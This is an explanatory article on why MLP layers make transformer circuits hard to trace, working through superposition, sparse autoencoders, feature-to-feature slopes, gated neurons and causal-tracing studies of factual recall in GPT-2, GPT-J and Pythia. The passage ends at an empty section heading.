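# Why MLP layers make transformer circuits hard to trace, and what causal interventions can recover

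## What circuit tracing asks of a transformer

Circuit tracing is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. A researcher takes a prompt and the word the model produced next, then works backwards through the network's internal activity, looking for a chain of intermediate steps that a person can understand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages, which are finding interpretable building blocks inside the model and then finding how those blocks act on one another to produce the output. One recent use, in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), is checking a model's written reasoning against its internal computation.

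Most large language models are transformers, and the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple feed-forward network) has been harder to trace than the rest of the transformer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made a lot of progress with small models by leaving the MLP layers out. They called this a major weakness of their work, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

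### The transformer block

A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector: a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and then an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

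x_mid = x + Attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so many experiments report the logit of a right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured this difference in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using unfinished sentences that mention two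 names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to", so the right name is Mary. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

Leaving aside biases and normalisation, the MLP layer has a short formula:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

The matrix W_in multiplies the stream vector to produce one number per neuron. There are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. The activation function σ then acts on each number separately. A simple choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Finally, W_out maps the results back to the size of the stream. Each neuron therefore has a row of W_in, which determines which inputs activate it, and a column of W_out, which determines what it adds to the stream when active.

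Because of the nonlinearity σ, a neuron may pass a change along on one input and block the same change on another. Without σ, the two matrices would combine into a single matrix, and we could read the effect of any input direction on any output direction from the weights.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The neuron looks like the natural unit to trace, and in image models it sometimes works well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles, and traced how the weights build them from simpler detectors. The same model has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons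 like these, called polysemantic, quickly make tracing difficult. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine individually.

Researchers have therefore mostly moved from neurons to features. A feature is a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this word is a Polish surname", together with a direction in activation space that represents it. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly that feature is active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe this picture in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also tried three definitions of "feature" without settling firmly on one, so researchers still use the word somewhat loosely.

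A feature's direction could line up with a single neuron, and there is some pressure for it to do so because σ acts on each neuron separately. It usually doesn't, and the main explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can give each feature a nearly perpendicular direction, and the overlap will seldom do much harm.

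The toy model in that paper had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the trained model represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbouring feature and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, but the positive ones remain as interference unless the network filters them out.

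It is less certain how far this carries over to large models, as the toy-model paper warns. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues ruled out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found neurons with mixed meanings. To explain this, they consider one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixture. Some features also have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, according to recent work cited in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

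The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active that feature is on this input, and b is a constant vector. The SAE computes the f_i from x with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the f_i, which drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Most of these features were far easier to interpret than the neurons, though the researchers took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient after-the-fact description.

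An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network. Training one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output identifies features in each, but does not show how the layer computes the output features from the input features.

### Circuits and interventions

That account would be part of a circuit, a graph of the computation responsible for some behaviour. Its nodes are pieces of that computation, and its edges are the influences between them. Researchers choose different nodes. Olah and colleagues use features, connected by the network's weights. Wang and colleagues use whole attention heads (the units that run in parallel inside an attention layer) and explain most of the Mary-and-John behaviour with 26 of them. Ameisen and colleagues use features, input tokens and output logits, and label each edge with how much one node contributed to another on a single prompt.

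To test whether a proposed node matters, researchers intervene by setting an internal activation to a specific value. They then run the rest of the model and measure what changes. They can choose the value in several ways.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. This is crude because zero is not a neutral value, and later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs, which removes the information that varies across the set and keeps what is common to all of it.

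Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on a second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, for example, the output of one MLP layer. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching finds the components that process the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a place, so a component that handles only grammar will produce much the same output in both runs, and patching will not detect it.

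The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was necessary for "Rome", while putting a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient. These tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply "Rome" on its own, replacing one of them in the Colosseum run changes nothing because the other still supplies it.

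When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still chose the right name reasonably well, except when they removed the first layer. But when they ablated all the later MLP layers together, the model could no longer do the task. The later layers therefore do something the task requires, even if they only keep the residual stream in a usable state, and a circuit made of attention heads can't represent it.

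The total effect of an intervention is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes in response. The direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its original value, so that the altered activation can reach the output only along the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect of removing a layer was larger than the total effect, even though removal can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The total effect was smaller because later layers compensated. When one attention layer was removed, a later one raised the same answer's logit more than usual, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, these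 responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

What counts as direct also depends on which nodes the researcher includes in the graph. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes a component's output only as it reaches one chosen receiver. Their "direct" paths from one attention head to another avoid all other heads but may run through MLP layers. This convention is reasonable for studying attention heads, but it treats MLP layers as part of the connections between nodes, so studying what happens inside an MLP layer requires a different graph.

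### On this input, and in general

We can ask whether a pre-MLP feature causes a post-MLP feature on a particular input, or across every input the model might receive. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a simple example to show how much the answers can differ.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what activates a certain post-MLP feature. In a sentence about a Polish footballer, patching shows that the feature stops firing when a pre-MLP feature for Polish surnames is changed. This shows that the Polish-surname feature matters in that sentence, but not what rule the layer follows in general. The post-MLP feature might fire for any Polish surname, for any surname at all, or for Polish surnames only in text about sport, and the patching result on this sentence would be the same in each case.

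Testing more sentences helps, but each result applies only to the sentence tested. Averaging the results gives an overall tendency but, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, discards the information about which connection mattered in which sentence. They want to know both input-dependent facts about a connection, which hold on one input only, and input-invariant facts, which follow from the weights and are the same for every input.

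When only the residual stream lies between two features, the input-invariant part of their connection is easy to compute. One feature adds a fixed direction to the stream and the other responds to a fixed direction, so the dot product of the two directions is a single number that holds for every input. An MLP layer in between prevents this calculation because the influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues try to make it possible again by replacing the layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to give the same outputs with few units active at a time. A researcher who does this must also find out whether the transcoder reaches those outputs by the same steps as the original layer.

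## One feature's path through one MLP layer

Let A be a feature that an SAE finds in the input of an MLP layer, and let B be a feature that a second SAE finds in the layer's output. The formula for how strongly A acts on B shows exactly where the rest of the input affects the result.

### The slope between two features

Suppose A is active at strength a. It then contributes a·d to the layer's input, where d is the direction in which A writes to the stream. If w_in,j is neuron j's row of W_in, the neuron's total input (leaving out normalisation, as before) is

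p_j = a (w_in,j · d) + c_j

Here c_j is everything else that reaches the neuron, which means the contributions of all other features at that token position plus the neuron's bias. The layer adds σ(p_j) times w_out,j, the neuron's column of W_out, to the stream. B reads the result along a direction e, so its reading is

B = Σ_j (e · w_out,j) σ(p_j)

If a rises by a tiny amount, B changes in proportion. The ratio between the two changes is the slope:

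∂B/∂a = Σ_j (e · w_out,j) σ'(p_j) (w_in,j · d)

Read from right to left, each term follows A through one neuron. The factor w_in,j · d is how much one unit of A adds to the neuron's total input. The factor σ'(p_j) is the slope of the activation function at that total input, or how much of a small change gets through. The factor e · w_out,j is how much one unit of the neuron's output adds to B. The two outer factors depend only on the weights and the feature directions, so they are the same for every input. The middle factor depends on the input because p_j includes c_j, which changes whenever any other feature that feeds the neuron changes.

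With ReLU, σ' is 1 when p_j is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the whole input determines whether each neuron is on or off. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose slope goes from about 0 to about 1 as p_j increases, so its neurons can also be partly on.

The layer's Jacobian is the table of slopes from every input to every output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the Jacobian of a ReLU layer as a sum over its active neurons of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Two inputs that turn on different neurons therefore have different Jacobians. A common attribution score multiplies the slope by A's activation, and Dunefsky and colleagues point out that both change with the input.

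GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so the slope for a single pair of features is a sum of 3,072 terms. Some terms will be close to zero, but SAE features tend to involve a great many neurons. The terms also have mixed signs. In a rough model where all 3,072 terms have the same size and random signs, most of them cancel, and the sum is typically about 55 times the size of one term. Switching off a random tenth of the neurons would then typically shift the sum by about a third of its usual size.

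GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so SAEs 32 times that wide would have 24,576 features on each side of the MLP layer. That makes about 604 million feature pairs and 1.9 trillion terms. Most features are inactive on any one token, and if 32 are active on each side, only 1,024 pairs remain. Listing the connections on one token is therefore feasible, but the same pair can have a different slope the next time it appears.

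### A layer with two neurons

A ReLU layer with two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Feature A has activation 1 and an input weight of 1 on both neurons. The output weights onto B are +2 and −3, and the rest of the input adds c₁ to one neuron and c₂ to the other:

B = 2 ReLU(a + c₁) − 3 ReLU(a + c₂)

To measure A's effect, we compute B with a = 1, compute it again with a = 0, and subtract. Three different prompts might give these results:

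| Rest of the input (c₁, c₂) | B with A | B without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −5) | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−5, −5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the rest of the input keeps the −3 neuron well below zero, so A affects B only through the +2 neuron. In the middle row, both neurons respond to A, and the −3 outweighs the +2. In the bottom row, neither neuron responds. A researcher who correctly ran the experiment on only one of these prompts would conclude that A excites B, that A inhibits B, or that the two are unconnected, depending on the prompt.

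The average effect is 1/3, which suggests a weak excitatory connection that exists on none of the three prompts. The average also depends on which prompts we pick. If we add a fourth prompt with c = (−5, 0), where the effect is −3, the average becomes −1/2.

In these cases the slope formula gives the same numbers as removing A, because no neuron switches partway through the change. With c = (−0.5, −5), the slope is 2, but removing A lowers B by only 1, because the +2 neuron switches off when a has fallen halfway. With c = (−2, −5), the slope and the removal effect are both 0, yet raising A from 1 to 4 would raise B by 4. So even on a single input, the slope can differ from the effect of removing A, and neither necessarily predicts the effect of a larger change.

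The equation for B, however, is short and covers every case. Anyone who knows the weights and what turns each neuron on understands this layer completely, even though its behavior depends on the input.

### Many neurons, and neurons that switch

Many neurons in an MLP layer matter for a given connection, and each neuron's role changes with the input. These two properties are easy to confuse, but they cause different problems. The neurons in the two-neuron layer change roles with the input, but there are only two of them to track. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with no activation function, every role would be fixed. Each slope would be a sum of 3,072 fixed numbers, which a computer could add up once and use for every prompt. When the neurons' roles change with the input, no single sum works for every prompt, and when there are thousands of neurons, the complete rule is too long to read.

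*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) give evidence that a few neurons may suffice. That would shorten the sum, but every remaining term would still contain σ'(p_j), which depends on the input. Evidence that slopes stay steady from one input to the next would help with that dependence instead, even if thousands of neurons contributed to each slope.

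Attention layers contain a nonlinearity too, but it does less damage. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, W_OV, and adds up the results using those weights. Once we hold the attention weights fixed, the head is linear. If A is active at position s and we read B at position t, the slope through the head is

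attention from t to s × (e · W_OV d)

Dunefsky and colleagues use this factorisation in their circuit analysis. The first number depends on the input, and the second depends only on the weights. Attention is never negative, so a head that carries A to B with a positive sign on one prompt never does so with a negative sign on another.

A ReLU layer also becomes linear once we fix which neurons are active. In an attention head, one input-dependent number, the attention weight, multiplies the whole connection between two positions, so it can be factored out. An MLP layer has a separate input-dependent setting for each neuron inside the sum, so there is no common factor. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so even when several heads carry the same connection, there are at most 12 attention weights to track, compared with 3,072 neuron settings. This comparison makes attention look somewhat simpler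 than it is, because it takes the attention pattern as given. Dunefsky and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which does not explain how the pattern arises.

### What gating changes

Most recent language models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input. If g_j and u_j are the two readings, the neuron outputs σ(g_j) u_j. By the product rule, its term in the slope is

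(e · w_out,j) [σ(g_j) (w_up,j · d) + σ'(g_j) u_j (w_gate,j · d)]

where w_gate,j and w_up,j are the weights that produce g_j and u_j. There are now two input-dependent parts where a plain neuron had one, and both σ(g_j) and u_j can grow very large. The reading u_j can also be negative. As a result, a single gated neuron can pass A on to B with a positive sign on one input and a negative sign on another. A single ReLU neuron cannot do that, and it took two of them to produce the sign change in the table above.

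Gating also adds some structure, which is clearest if we remove σ. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers of this kind, where each neuron multiplies its two readings. The output is then a sum over pairs of input features, and the weights determine one coefficient for every combination of two input features and an output feature. The slope from A to B still depends on the input, but it is a sum of the activations of the features present, with fixed weights. The complete rule is therefore a table of coefficients. For two dictionaries of 24,576 features, the table has about 7 trillion entries, though only a tiny fraction of them matter on any given token.

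With an ordinary activation function, the table is incomplete because the function also introduces interactions among three or more features. This may matter less where neurons are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that a gated neuron at high activation behaves roughly like a simple product and responds mainly to one direction in the input. That direction is the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors when u_j is positive, and their difference when u_j is negative. They therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of u_j. The approximation is worse at lower activations.

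### Computation in superposition

Computation in superposition is the main explanation for why training doesn't give every computation its own neurons, though in principle it could. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it could if each had its own neurons. This is a stronger claim than saying that one vector stores many features, because the neurons must also compute useful functions of the features that share them.

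Elhage and colleagues trained a layer of 40 hidden ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features of decreasing importance. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the layer has room for 20 features. When features were often present, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% every neuron responded to a mixture of features. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to keep responding to only one.

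In one pattern in these networks, x₁ and x₂ share a neuron. Its input weights are 2 from x₁ and −½ from x₂, and its output weights are ½ to x₁'s answer and 2 to x₂'s answer. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron adds 2 × ½ = 1 to x₁'s answer, which is correct, but it also adds 2 × 2 = 4 to x₂'s answer, which should be 0. Another neuron cancels this error by subtracting heavily from x₂'s answer whenever x₁ is positive, and a ReLU on the output removes anything below zero. If x₁ and x₂ are both active, x₂'s answer comes out too low, but sparse features are seldom active together. Someone who traced only the first neuron would report a strong connection from x₁ to x₂'s answer, although the network as a whole suppresses it.

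Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give a construction that goes much further. The task is to take m features, each either 0 or 1, and compute the logical AND of every pair. The obvious solution gives each pair a neuron that computes ReLU(x_k + x_l − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features this takes 499,500 neurons. The construction shares them as follows:

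1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. The neuron's output is then the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none are active.
2. To read off "x_k AND x_l", find all the neurons whose subsets contain both features, and average their outputs.

Suppose 20 neurons have both x_k and x_l in their input subsets. If only those two features are active, all 20 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. Now suppose the only active features are x_k and an unrelated feature x_q, and 2 of the 20 subsets include x_q. Those 2 neurons receive both active features and output 1, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. Errors like this stay small when few features are active and the subset sizes are well chosen.

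The slope from x_k to "x_k AND x_l" in this layer is close to 1 when x_l is present and close to 0 when it is absent. This dependence on x_l is part of the AND function, so a dedicated neuron would have it too, and a method should not average it away. Sharing neurons adds a second kind of input-dependence, such as the effect of x_q, which is unrelated to the function and which a good explanation could leave out. The slope formula mixes the two kinds.

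The number of neurons in the construction grows roughly as m^(2/3), even if the inputs are themselves in superposition, whereas the number of pairs grows as m². These rates leave out large powers of log m. In the simplest version of the proof, the width grows as the eighth power of log m, which is about 5 million for 1,000 features, ten times as many neurons as the obvious solution needs. The result shows what is possible in very large layers, but it is weak evidence about a layer of 3,072 neurons. A related theorem in the same paper is more suggestive. It shows that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains a readable version of every pairwise AND, so training would not have to find a special arrangement.

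There is also a limit to how many features can share a layer's neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for tasks like pairwise ANDs, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For n = 3,072, that is about 1.2 million, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. This is far below the exponential limit on storing features, but a limit near a million would still allow hundreds of features per neuron.

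It is less clear whether ordinary training finds such solutions. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas and found a similar scheme in the weights. Inputs that belong together in a formula had matching weights to the same set of neurons, and different formulas used overlapping sets. As the formulas became more complex, the network could no longer fit these sets, and its accuracy broke down.

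Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, report a contrasting result for an earlier toy model that had seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. They found that its architecture accidentally mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and that the network scored well by fitting this mixture. On sparse inputs with clean targets, it did no better than a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. A network that had learned the mixed targets fell back to the same level as soon as training continued on clean ones. It may matter that this network, unlike the one for absolute values, has no ReLU on its output to remove negative interference.

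Some small trained networks compute in superposition, at least one only appeared to, and none of the evidence here directly demonstrates it in a full-sized language model. The tracing problem does not depend on whether full-sized models compute this way. If features are spread over many neurons for any reason, the slope between two features has the same form.

### How dense the map is in trained models

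Counting nonzero slopes would overstate how many of those 604 million possible connections a real layer uses, because shared neurons produce small slopes everywhere. Olah gives an informal example, not a measurement, in which one active feature is spread over 10 neurons. He expects the Jacobian to contain one strong channel for the feature itself and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help to represent. The weak channels are real slopes, but he considers them an artefact of superposition and not worth modelling.

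Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the slopes directly, and also tried to find features that make the map sparser. They trained two SAEs together, one on the input x of an MLP layer and one on its output y. Each SAE keeps the 32 most active features on a token and sets the rest to zero, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 slopes can be nonzero. The training loss penalises the size of these slopes as well as the reconstruction errors:

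loss = error(x) + error(y) + (λ/32²) Σ |slope|

Setting λ to 0 gives two ordinary SAEs. Calculating every slope for a batch of 1,000 tokens would produce around a trillion numbers, which is why nobody had trained SAEs this way before. Farnik and colleagues calculated slopes only for active features and derived the slope formula by hand, which reduced the calculation to three matrix multiplications and a few steps that take little compute. On a small model, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

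Farnik and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. The features scored about as well as ordinary SAE features on an automatic test of interpretability, and with a moderate λ they preserved the model's predictions nearly as well. To check whether the penalty had just shrunk all the slopes equally, Farnik and colleagues compared measures that count all slopes with measures that mostly reflect the largest ones. The measures that count all slopes fell while the others stayed about the same, so the map had mainly become sparser.

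They then repeated the experiment on models with random weights. The maps were much denser, and the penalty helped less, which suggests that the sparsity partly reflects structure the model learned in training. With ordinary SAEs, the trained model's map was only somewhat sparser than the random model's. Features chosen to reconstruct activations evidently don't match the layer's computation very well. The map's density therefore depends on the choice of features as much as on the layer, and a dense map between two ordinary SAEs doesn't prove that the layer's computation is dense.

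A slope describes only the effect of tiny changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested larger ones. They varied one input feature on a given token, held the other input features fixed, and plotted one output feature. Of 10,000 such plots, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it, and 2% had another shape. In a larger test, they lowered the input feature by 1 (its typical value was 2.5). The slope correctly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs. Most of the failures were pairs with a threshold nearby.

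This is good evidence that slopes and interventions usually agree on a single input, but it doesn't show that the connections are the same on all inputs. In the two-neuron layer, B is a straight-line function of A both when c = (0, −5) and when c = (0, 0), but the slope is +2 in the first case and −1 in the second. Interventions that hold everything else fixed also hold c fixed, so they don't reveal this change in slope.

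An appendix to the same paper has some figures on that variation. For each pair of features, Farnik and colleagues collected the slope on every token where it was nonzero, in 10,000 documents:

| Model and layer | Size of slope (median pair) | Standard deviation across tokens (median pair) | Tokens per pair (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 | 3 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 | 2 |
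| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 | 6 |

The typical spread is about a quarter of the typical slope in the two smaller models, and nearly 40% in the largest. These slopes seem to vary much less than those of a connection that flips from +2 to −1. Some strong connections also make sense. In the largest model, one pair of features responds to the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" and "couldn". The 12 largest slopes for this pair all lie between 0.389 and 0.399.

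I would not rely heavily on these numbers, though, including as evidence for a general rule about MLP layers. Half the pairs appeared on six tokens or fewer, which is very little data for estimating a spread. The penalty also makes the relationships closer to linear than they are with ordinary SAEs. The Pythia models use plain GELU layers, so the figures don't cover gated neurons, whose slopes can vary in more ways.

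The biggest problem is that the table covers only tokens where A and B were both active. It leaves out tokens where A was active and B was not, because the output SAE sets every feature outside its top 32 to zero, which makes the slope onto such a feature zero by definition. In the two-neuron layer, B's reading is positive only when c = (0, −5). If B counts as active only when its reading is positive, the same procedure would skip the other two prompts and record a constant slope of +2.

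## Finding the layer but not the computation in factual recall

Most interventions on language models act on something much larger than the connection between two features, such as a layer's whole output at one token position, so researchers do not have to trace thousands of neurons. Factual recall is a good test of how much this approach can recover, because several groups have studied it in detail and their results are hard to reconcile.

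### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing to find the internal states that carry a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a language model should continue with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every internal state.
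2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token position put back the state saved in step 1. Let the model recompute everything after that point.

If the probability of "Seattle" is higher in step 3 than in step 2, the restored state carried information needed for the answer. Repeating step 3 for every layer and position gives a map of where that information is. Each entry requires a separate run, which gradient approximations to patching avoid.

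The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points, and this peak was unexpectedly at the last token of the subject, in layer 15. Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs over a block of neighbouring layers, to separate their effects. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

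Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers contribute to recall or the information only passes through at that point. They restored a state at the last subject token as before, but kept the MLP layers at that token frozen at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention layers produced no such pattern. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to add something the model needs for recall, which is already present in the states at higher layers.

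This is good evidence about which layer matters, but the restored vector contains everything the model has computed about the Space Needle at that point, including that it is a tower and that tourists visit it. The experiment doesn't separate the city from the rest, or show how an MLP layer gets from the name to the city.

### Editing a fact in a layer that doesn't hold it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing weights. Their method, ROME, treats W_out in one MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the layer's average neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, and the value is an output vector chosen to make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then changes W_out just enough to map this key to this value. On a standard benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

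The edit may have worked without overwriting the stored fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that a model could store any given fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. If they are right, an edit could succeed in a layer that had never held the original fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, then edited the fact at nine layers in turn. The tracing score was the share of the probability lost to noise that restoration recovered. For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score one half.

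At layer 6, the default for editing this model, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeds so often that there is little variation left to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This makes a near-zero correlation less surprising, but the high scores are also evidence against inferring where a fact is stored from where edits succeed. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits to those layers, where editors usually work, still succeeded. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where success varied more. Tracing scores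 explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. They explained the most when the model had to recover the right answer from a noisy subject, a task almost the same as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to store it. They don't think causal tracing is wrong, but it measures where the model carries information during normal processing, while editing measures where a change can override the answer.

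### From athletes' names to their sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the lookup itself, neuron by neuron. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They chose factual recall because they expected it to involve heavy superposition. A model benefits from knowing as many facts as it can, and it never has to look up Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token, so the two lookups can share neurons without interfering.

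They first narrowed the problem to five MLP layers, 2 to 6. Early attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, and these MLP layers then convert the combined name into a vector from which a fixed linear projection can extract the sport. When run alone with the summed name tokens as input, the five layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

The layers must do something nonlinear, since adding separate scores for first names and surnames can't represent every possible set of facts. Suppose Adam Smith and Will Driver played baseball, while Adam Driver and Will Smith played basketball. The two baseball players' scores would add up to the same total as the two basketball players' scores, because both totals contain the same four names. No threshold could put both baseball players on one side and both basketball players on the other. The model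 needs something like a logical AND of the two names, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues.

Nanda and colleagues considered two ways in which the layers might compute the sport from a name. In the first, single-step lookup, neurons in all five layers work in parallel. Each responds to particular combinations of names and adds directly to the representation of the right sport. If so, cutting the connections between the MLP layers should do little damage, but path patching showed that cutting them broke the lookup. The layers build on one another's outputs, and no single layer produces the sport.

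The second hypothesis was hashing, in which early layers turn each full name into an arbitrary code and later layers look the code up. Pure hashing predicts that the sport is unreadable until the lookup, but the representation of the sport improved gradually over the five layers. The mechanism could combine the two hypotheses, though nobody found a description of it much shorter than the weights.

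They could therefore say which layers do the lookup, what goes into it and how to read the result, but not what the neurons in between compute. Their best guess, which they couldn't confirm, is that there isn't much more interpretable structure to find. Pure memorisation gives a network no general rule to learn, so the computation may have no meaningful intermediate steps. They also trained toy models to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers and found them no easier to interpret, even though they knew all the data. They recommend treating these layers as a large lookup table and studying how later layers use its output.

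This is a reasonable compromise for athletes' sports, but it may not work for behaviour that depends on a general rule. Recall can also involve more than one lookup. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms contribute additively to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked individual attention connections and found that information from the relation reaches the prediction before information from the subject.

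### When later layers compensate

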